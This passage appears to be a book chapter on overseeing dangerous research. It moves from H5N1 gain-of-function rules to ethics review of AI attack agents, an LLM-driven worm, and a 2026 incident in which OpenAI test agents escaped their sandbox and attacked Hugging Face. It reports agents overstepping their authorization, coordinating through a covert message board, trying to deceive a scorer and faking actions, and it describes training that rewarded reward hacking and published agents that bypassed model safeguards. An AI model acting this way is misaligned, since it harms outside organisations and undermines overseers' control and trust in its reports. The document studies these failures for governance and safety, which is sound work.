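The board saw the manuscripts that autumn, after the experiments were over. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never asked for such a redaction before. The journals were willing, provided the government found a way to send the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them. No such system existed, and officials found it very hard to create one under American export-control and freedom-of-information laws.

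On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more than two months to write rules. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting of 22 people in Geneva, many of them flu researchers. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

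The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials explained how the findings might help people watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence for the manuscript.

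Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. The members may also have reached it because of something they learned. Their options had changed too. Without a way to share the details selectively, they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing.

The review also came too late to affect the greater danger. Both laboratories already had the viruses in their freezers, and Fouchier had described his result at a conference the previous September. If reviewers had seen the proposals before the experiments began, they could have asked whether a safer experiment would answer the question, or whether the work should happen at all.

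### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The US government issued its first general policy on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. It required agencies that funded biology to check their projects for dual-use research of concern. The policy covered work that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and that researchers expected to have one of seven effects, which overlapped heavily with Fink's list. A second policy in 2014 made universities responsible for the first check and required them to appoint review committees.

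In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the same agency shipped flu samples contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals. (Gain of function means giving an organism a new ability or strengthening an existing one.) The pause at first affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

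The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review process. A panel of officials would assess proposals for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens before the department funded them. This fixed the timing problem of 2011, but the process was not very open. The department did not publish the panel members' names, and the panel received only a handful of projects in the following years. New H5N1 work by Kawaoka and Fouchier was among the first it approved.

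A May 2024 policy combined the reviews for dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. He also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June the NIH told researchers how it would suspend or terminate such projects.

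The 120 days ended in early September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for the NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced it to researchers on 28 July.

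### The procedure since July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the old criteria almost unchanged but attaches a much harsher consequence to meeting them. Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the policy's seven categories already appeared in Fink's report. The categories are even closer to the 2012 list, which dropped Fink's weaponisation category and added categories for making a population more susceptible to a pathogen and for recreating an extinct pathogen. A footnote to the new policy adds mirror organisms.

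Officials have dropped the list of 15 agents, so the rules cover any biological agent if the research could do serious damage to society. Work that aims at one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of producing it, can no longer receive federal money. Work that only might produce one is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it after the following steps:

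1. Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher states in writing whether the project falls into either category.
2. If it may do so, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project, they add a full assessment and a plan to keep the experiment out of the prohibited category. The plan can include changes to the experiment, tighter computer security and early warning to journals.
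4. A single national board advises the agency whether to fund the work, normally within 90 days.
5. Once the work begins, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the results may have crossed into the prohibited category, the researcher must stop immediately and report this within 24 hours.

The national board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not dangerous. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. If random audits were the only way to catch a false statement, a dishonest applicant would face at most a one-in-four chance of that penalty, or 1.25 years without funding on average. But the agencies also read the statements, and colleagues may report a violation.

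This procedure fixes much of what went wrong in 2011. Reviewers assess a project before it is funded and continue to do so during the experiment, and their decision has consequences for the researcher. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, says the government could no longer fund Fouchier and Kawaoka's bird flu work.

The policy also changes what reviewers do. Under the earlier rules, officials weighed a dangerous experiment's benefits against its risks and could approve it. Now the board mainly checks that a project doesn't fall into a prohibited category, although under a footnote people must still weigh a contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. Decisions therefore depend heavily on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a mere possibility. The policy defines the lower standard as an outcome that experts would expect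 with "non-trivial likelihood", but it doesn't define the higher one, so two honest committees could classify the same experiment differently.

Microbiologists fear that cautious officials will stop too much research. The American Society for Microbiology said that the broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer the government to spend money on safer facilities and training. The objection has some force, because testing whether a vaccine will still work against next year's virus may require making a similar one. However, better facilities prevent accidents but don't stop someone from copying a published method.

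The rules apply only to institutions that receive federal money for biology. These institutions must also look for dangerous work funded by others and report it each year, but the prohibition covers only federally funded research. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension of May 2025 stays in place until the new system is running, even for projects that the board might approve.

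Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves foreign countries or people that the government has listed as a concern. A scientist who uses AI to design a more transmissible virus needs the board's review only if a proposal includes plans to make it. The policy includes a group to monitor AI in biology but gives it no power over projects.

AI companies have partly filled this gap by refusing requests. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of suspected biological misuse of its models. According to Wain-Hobson, the users in all five had tried to hide who they were and get round the safeguards. One academic objected that a company could now decide whether a line of research was dangerous and shut it down. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said that judging whether such work belongs to a weapons programme takes much more context, including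 the researcher's publications, institution and funding. Neither a company nor a university committee is well placed to judge alone, because the company sees little of this context and the committee, which knows the researcher, never sees what they ask the model.

### Why ethics boards miss AI projects

University ethics boards generally do not check AI research for misuse, though people outside universities often assume they do. Most American universities have an institutional review board (IRB), a type of board that Congress and federal agencies created after scandals in which doctors experimented on patients without their consent. The board checks whether participants understand what they are agreeing to and whether the risks to them are reasonable. If a project has no human participants and uses no private data about people, the board usually has nothing to review.

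When an ethics board reviews a study, the federal rules tell it not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This sensibly stops boards from blocking a study because they dislike its political implications. But the rules cover only research on human subjects, so a team can train a program to break into hospitals' computers and test it on its own machines without an ethics board's approval. The team would probably have to contact the board if it surveyed twenty students about the program.

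AI has no equivalent of the Fink list, which names the kinds of biology experiments that should be reviewed for potential misuse. A biologist can ask whether an experiment makes a pathogen more transmissible, but it is harder to name the outcomes that should trigger a review of an AI project, because a single model has many abilities and gains new ones when somebody connects it to tools. Attack agents are one of the easier cases because their makers intend them to break into computers, so a reviewer could identify them from the title of the proposal.

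### Impact statements and a review tied to funding

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering harms as well as benefits. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical problems, and the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on those grounds. In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute welcomed the requirement but warned that it could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived work. The institute wanted researchers to consider a project's effects before starting it, and suggested that they publish their expected results and social impacts in advance, as some psychologists do with their hypotheses.

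NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer questions about their paper, including whether it discusses possible harm to society, and can mark a question as not applicable. A later version also includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. The checklist is easier to complete and to compare across papers, but reviewers still read it only after the authors have built the model and often put the paper online.

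Stanford University tried reviewing AI projects before funding them. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers applying for grants from the university's AI institute had to describe how their project could harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of scholars from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes or recommend further steps. The institute released the money only after the researchers had completed the process. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, reported in 2021 that it had covered 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

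These numbers are encouraging, since many researchers might have resented the scheme. But they measure what applicants thought of the review and cannot show whether it prevented any harm. Respondents also knew they might apply to the same institute again, which may have made them less critical. The scheme depended on one internal grant programme for enforcement, so researchers with other funding could avoid it, and it could not cover companies, which build the most capable models.

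### What security conferences require

Researchers who build attack agents mostly publish at computer security conferences. Conferences matter more than journals for a career in computer science, so their organisers have some power over what researchers do. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, compared the ethics rules that six of the main security conferences set for 2026. In the table, "conditional" means the organisers ask for an item only in some circumstances or merely encourage it.

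| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of harms and benefits | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
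| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper that deals with ethics inadequately, but AsiaCCS and EuroS&P give authors only a sentence or two on what they expect. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules, which require authors to identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. Authors must also describe how they reduced the harm or list any remaining risks.

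None of the six requires every author to discuss misuse. That is understandable for a conference that also receives papers on passwords and encryption, but it leaves a gap for attack agents, whose main danger is misuse. Rejection is also a weak penalty, since the authors can still post the paper and code themselves.

### An audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito, of the Vienna University of Technology, examined what researchers who build such agents report. They looked for papers published from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that write attack code without using it. A search of the Scopus database in June 2026 returned 215 candidates, of which they kept 35. They then checked 186 papers that cited either of two early works in the field and kept another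 19, mostly preprints.

They rated each of the 54 papers on 11 points. Some came from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for research on computer networks, and others from the conference rules. For most points, they recorded whether the authors had addressed it explicitly, partly or not at all. Happe rated all the papers, two AI models rated them again using the same written guide, and both researchers then looked at every disagreement.

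| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the experiment or its immediate target | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the system | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the code | 21 | 39% |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 | 31% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |

Almost all the teams took precautions to keep the agent from damaging the laboratory or its targets, such as running it in a closed environment or having a person confirm its commands. These precautions don't stop someone else from downloading the agent and removing them. Twenty-one teams released their code, and six others printed attack prompts in their papers. Only four said they were withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons.

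Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, only seven (23%) reported a concrete measure against it, compared with one of the other 23 (4%). With so few papers, this difference could be due to chance. Authors who mentioned misuse were also more likely to give general advice, such as installing updates. Surprisingly, authors who released code or prompts mentioned misuse more often (70%) than those who released neither (44%). Perhaps releasing something made them feel they had to address the risk.

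None of the nine teams that bypassed a model's safeguards reported telling the company that made the model. In ordinary computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a product is expected to tell its maker privately before publishing, and the one team in the audit that found new software flaws did so. Happe and Cito suggest extending this custom to the safeguards of AI models. They found that only two teams acknowledged that better models would make their agent more dangerous. Anyone can replace the model inside a published agent with a newer one, so a tool that barely worked at release may work much better a year later.

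The figures cover only what authors wrote in their papers. A team may have warned a company, consulted a security agency or refused requests for its code without mentioning it. Happe and Cito say they are not judging anyone's conduct. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so their authors did not break them.

The low figure for concrete measures depends partly on what counts as one. Happe and Cito counted reporting a flaw or bypass, restricting access, and giving defenders advice specific to AI. Only one of the 54 papers had a new software flaw to report. Twenty-three teams said nothing about releasing their code, and some may have kept it private because of the risk. On the most generous assumptions, 70% of the papers contain some countermeasure, while 96% show some awareness of danger. That gap is much smaller, but the 70% figure assumes reasons that the researchers never stated.

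Happe and Cito wrote one of the two early papers used in the search, and they included their own work in the audit. They say that instructing a model not to refuse goes back to both papers. Insiders may judge colleagues too gently, but Happe and Cito seem to have been willing to criticize their own earlier practice.

Happe and Cito doubt that the new conference rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing a good ethics section. Research on an agent that attacks machines in a sealed laboratory doesn't need an ethics board's approval, and the makers of an agent that uses only known flaws have no new ones to disclose. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors directly what they have done to prevent misuse and how defenders can protect themselves.

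### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a worm directed by a language model. Anyone can download and run the model, so no company can cut off the worm's access to it.

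The group ran 15 seven-day tests on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The worm spread without human guidance to an average of 20.4 machines per test, or about 62% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had given every machine at least one security flaw, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The 62% therefore shows that such a worm can sustain itself on a vulnerable network, but it does not predict how far one would spread through a real company. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, said in *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) that there is usually a meaningful gap between what people can create in a laboratory and the damage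 they can do outside it. He said that AI systems are clumsy and can set off alarms, although he expected them to improve.

The group put its discussion of ethics before the introduction and cited the USENIX Security rules as an example of the standard it followed. Before publication, it consulted several university offices and told a number of Canadian government bodies about the threat. Guan and colleagues say in a Q&A published with the paper that the government bodies included science, security and defence authorities. The conversations influenced how the group contained the worm, what it published and how it planned to control access.

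The researchers did not give the worm any way to hide or cover its tracks, because they could prove their point without one. They kept the code private, did not name the model and removed parts of the method from the paper. They promised to publish the test network and their containment practices so that others could work on defences. Qualified researchers may request the worm itself for defensive work, subject to vetting and an agreement on how they use it. The university was still setting up the procedure for these requests in June.

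As described, this is close to what Happe and Cito ask for. The group identified the people its work could affect, weighed the harms, gave its reasons for going ahead, restricted the code and offered advice to defenders. Conference rules evidently can shape how a careful team presents its work, and perhaps how it does the research. But the group's ethics statement does not mention anyone outside the team who had to approve the project before it began. University and government officials advised the researchers, who themselves concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

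### Whether they should have built it

One reason to build the worm was that many experts had wrongly assumed that freely available models were too weak to drive one. Much of the public debate was about the most powerful models, which companies can restrict to selected customers. If small models are also dangerous, those restrictions protect people less than they seem to. An experiment could show the danger of small models far more convincingly than an argument. Earlier studies had tested whether AI agents could break into machines and whether they could copy themselves, but not whether they could do both across a varied network.

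The researchers add that criminals and governments are probably doing similar work, so keeping quiet would have left only defenders uninformed. David Lie, a computer scientist at Toronto who reviewed the paper but did not help build the worm, called it a "wake-up call", according to Scientific American. The prototype also left traces that defenders can learn to look for.

One argument against the work is that a working worm now exists and somebody could steal it. The group also could not redact its main finding, that such a worm can be built, and this alone may persuade attackers to try an approach they might otherwise have dismissed. Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, said in the New York Times article reprinted in The Star that only a perfectly secure system could defend against such a worm and that nobody can currently build such a system. Specialists were already urging the defences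 that the group recommends, such as faster updates and dividing a network into separate parts, so defenders may have learned mostly that they should hurry.

The claim that others are probably building the same thing also needs more support than the group gives it. Anyone who wants to do dangerous research can make this claim, and others can rarely check it. If the claim is wrong, publication could start the competition it was meant to respond to.

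A reviewer who saw the proposal could have asked for a weaker experiment, in which the program left a harmless marker on each machine it broke into instead of a working copy of itself. That would have shown that a small model can attack many kinds of machine, and it would have left much less to steal. It would not have shown that the program can keep spreading on its own, which was the group's question. The main disagreement is over whether that extra knowledge justified building a working worm, and the answer depends on how strongly governments and companies would have reacted to the weaker result.

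The group has a reasonable case for its answer, given how much it withheld and how modest the prototype was, but a weaker case for making that decision itself. A biologist who asked the US government for money to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily would now be refused, or would at least have to satisfy a university committee and a national board first. An outright ban would be harder to justify for worms, because engineers can repair a vulnerable computer much faster than doctors can immunise a population. Independent reviewers might well have let the Toronto project go ahead on almost the same terms, but they could also have refused before the group had written any code that needed protecting.

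## Containing dangerous experiments

Containment is the form of restraint that lets dangerous work go ahead. Microbiologists routinely grow lethal viruses in rooms designed to contain them, and the Toronto team ran its worm on an isolated network. With containment in place, a reviewer can approve a project that would otherwise be too dangerous. The safety of everyone outside then depends on the barrier, and in the summer of 2026 several AI companies learned that their barriers had failed.

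### Biosafety levels

Microbiologists sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, which resemble the four levels of risk that biologists agreed on at Asilomar.

| Level | Typical organism | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing and an ordinary bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or make a spray |
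| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Cabinets for all work with the organism, double doors, and air that flows only inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air, and treatment of all waste |

Biologists choose a containment level mainly by what the organism could do if it escaped. They ask how severe the disease is, whether it spreads through the air, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The procedure matters too, since growing a microbe by the litre is riskier than keeping a few drops. Containment has to be strong enough for the worst plausible outcome, because even a careless laboratory has no escapes on most days.

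Containment can fail even at the strictest levels. In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, in southern England, caught foot-and-mouth disease. The virus matched a strain from the 1960s that no longer circulated among animals. A government-funded research institute and its neighbour, the vaccine maker Merial, both used the strain at Pirbright, a few kilometres away. They worked at the highest British containment level for animal diseases. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the old drains that carried both organisations' waste water to a treatment plant. The doors and cabinets seem to have worked as intended. Heavy rain probably washed the virus to the surface, and lorries from building work on the site carried contaminated soil past the farm. People at Pirbright had known for years that the drains needed work,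 but they had not agreed who should pay.

### Barriers for AI agents

AI developers have counterparts to most of these barriers. They run an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a virtual machine that should prevent it from affecting anything outside. They limit its permissions, for example by letting it read a file but not change it. They monitor what it does so that a person or a program can stop it. The strictest measure is an air gap, which completely disconnects a computer or network from the internet. An agent behind an air gap can still damage the machines inside, but it cannot reach anyone else's unless somebody moves data or equipment between them.

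Developers have no agreed scale for deciding which experiments need which of these. Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, but it wrote them mainly to keep people from stealing or misusing its models, and much less to contain an agent during a test.

Unlike a virus, an agent can search for weaknesses in its containment. Suppose a barrier stops 9,999 of every 10,000 escape attempts. A single agent that tries once will almost certainly fail. If 20,000 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, the barrier no longer holds any of them. A second barrier of the same quality would cut the chance of any escape to about 0.02%, but only if the two barriers fail independently and no route bypasses both.

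AI developers also know less about what they are containing. A biologist usually knows which pathogen an experiment involves before choosing a laboratory, but AI developers run many of these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so they have to choose the containment before they have the results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure began in July 2026 with a routine test of how good OpenAI's models were at cyberattacks. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a real software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a secret string of characters. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

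Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all of them could install software through the same internal service, just as the two organisations at Pirbright shared drains. OpenAI had accepted this because some tests need outside software.

OpenAI had two months of warnings. On 8 May an agent in a training run, stuck on a task whose files were online, tried and failed to reach the internet through the shared service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents but advised that the test could continue.

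On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew of. The managers responsible for security incidents still did not understand that the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

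METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of the next six days. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages for other agents. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They opened mailboxes, gave each other assignments and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The agent that had started the message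 board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments.

On the morning of 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in all. Of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

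Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face discovered the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

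Two days later an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents had broken into its internal research systems. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

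### What the agents wanted

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They had an AI model classify why 100 agents had joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It classified 97 as having joined to learn about or access the program that would score them, 89 to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 to get credentials or shared equipment, and 21 to help the other agents.

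Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, which let them work out the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to deceive this scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain actions that the agents had faked, all apparently as small trials. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so any of the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the flag, and the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

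OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. Under both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The accounts overlap because many agents had both motives, and the investigators warn that the motives were often hard to tell apart.

Impossible tasks did much to push the agents towards this behaviour. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented more trouble than adding another firewall. But impossible tasks are hard to identify in advance, because a task that no model has solved may be difficult rather than impossible.

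The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and others asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would manipulate a real person. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did so.

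Training seems to have taught the agents some of this. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for copying a hidden answer or taking control of part of its environment. In one of the training runs behind the model, such probing became more common over time. This is the reward hacking described earlier, and it fits Wilczek's claim that incentives drive behaviour. The agents pursued the score because training had rewarded them for doing so, and their intelligence made them better at it.

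These findings have unusual limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material, although METR says the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. METR wants future investigations to cover both, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

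### How often agents have broken out

Other developers checked their own tests and found more breaches. The counts below come from OpenAI, METR, Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

| Developer | Outsiders its agents broke into | Number of runs | Apparent cause |
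|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and customers' accounts at other services | About 700 agents out of tens of thousands | A way out through a shared internal service |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | More than 141,000 | A testing partner's environment was still connected to the internet |
| Meta | One company | Not reported | A similar mistake |
| Google | Three companies | Not reported | Not reported |

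In one of Anthropic's cases, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and it reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the three organisations learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round a sandbox's limits and copied test answers from a public website, which is cheating but not a break-in. METR cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

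Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs are a rate of about one in 47,000. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 16,000 and one in 230,000. At one in 47,000, a laboratory that made a million runs a year would expect about 21 break-ins.

The rate would be higher if Anthropic counted only the runs in which a break-in was possible. Its 141,000 runs probably include many without a working internet connection, in which no agent could have reached a real company. No total number of runs is available for Meta or Google, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies' agents are more or less prone to break-ins than Anthropic's.

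OpenAI's figures show why a rate per run can mislead when agents don't decide independently. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of the agents attacked Hugging Face, but more than 90% of those already on the message board did. A test of ten isolated agents would probably have missed the danger, which appeared only once agents could share a discovery and see others acting on it.

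### Whether "hostile" is the right word

About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation, so they were hostile by the earlier definition, which does not depend on motive. Some of the people closest to the incident would probably object to that word. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. One agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers because it considered the ethical risk huge. Willison files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks".

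The word "accidental" fits OpenAI's part in the attack, since nobody there wanted it, but not the agents' part, since they chose a target and carried on despite knowing they had no permission.

The incidents required both a security failure and a misaligned agent, so preventing either would have been enough to stop them. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who doubts that it threatens human survival, regard the incidents as mainly failures of engineering. A good deal of evidence supports this view. A partner of Anthropic's left a test connected to the internet, and OpenAI's staff let one run continue after an alarm. These failures explain how the agents got out, but not what they did next. A chess program on a badly secured computer would not break into another company.

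The case for keeping the word "hostile" is that the agents' motive makes no difference to the victim. Hugging Face could not read the agents' reasoning while they were moving through its servers, so it had to shut them out, replace credentials and call the police, just as it would have done with criminals. Similarly, it would not help a hospital whose records went offline to learn that the intruder only wanted a better test score.

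Motive does matter for predicting what such agents will do next. An agent that wants a score has no reason to continue once it gets one, and a developer can change how it is scored. OpenAI says that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This preliminary result from the company's own test suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. An agent that wanted to do harm would be harder to stop by changing the setting.

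The agents were numerous, capable and clever, as in Wilczek's phrase. But they were not paranoiacs, since they did not expect anyone to attack them, and there is little sign that they were vicious. Because they did damage without either trait, an army of harmful agents is easier to produce by accident than his phrase suggests. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last that people will get.

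### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 a group of AI and security researchers published an open letter on containment. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, and so did Papernot, who had led the Toronto worm project. It had 463 signatures from 34 countries when dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported on it, and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom. The signatories made three recommendations:

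1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, and should "initially default to air gapping" those models.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safe ways of giving such models more access, including to the internet.
3. Organisations should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

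The signatories partly agree with the sceptics about what went wrong. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Walsh, a signatory who organised the KAIST boycott, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment and giving the agents fewer permissions, could have prevented some of the breaches.

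The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, is less hopeful in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It expects that making computer security strong enough to contain AI robustly will take years, and that models will improve faster than security does. This view and the more hopeful one can both be right. Disconnecting the partner's test would have prevented Anthropic's breaches, but OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, and a developer who wants to keep a partial connection has to expect agents to find more.

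If "deploy" is meant literally, the first recommendation would take most of the best models off the market until the new body had agreed on standards. These models can now help with cyberattacks, so they would be air-gapped by default, and their customers use them over the internet. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes the recommendation as a demand to disconnect models during testing. That is much easier to defend, because a developer testing an unreleased model knows least about it and has usually removed its safeguards.

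Reporting may be the most useful of the three. Walsh compares it to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns, and says that countries can share reports without adopting the same rules. In July, METR and Redwood Research had to settle the scope of their inquiry with OpenAI, whereas air accident investigators do not need the airline's agreement on what they may look into.

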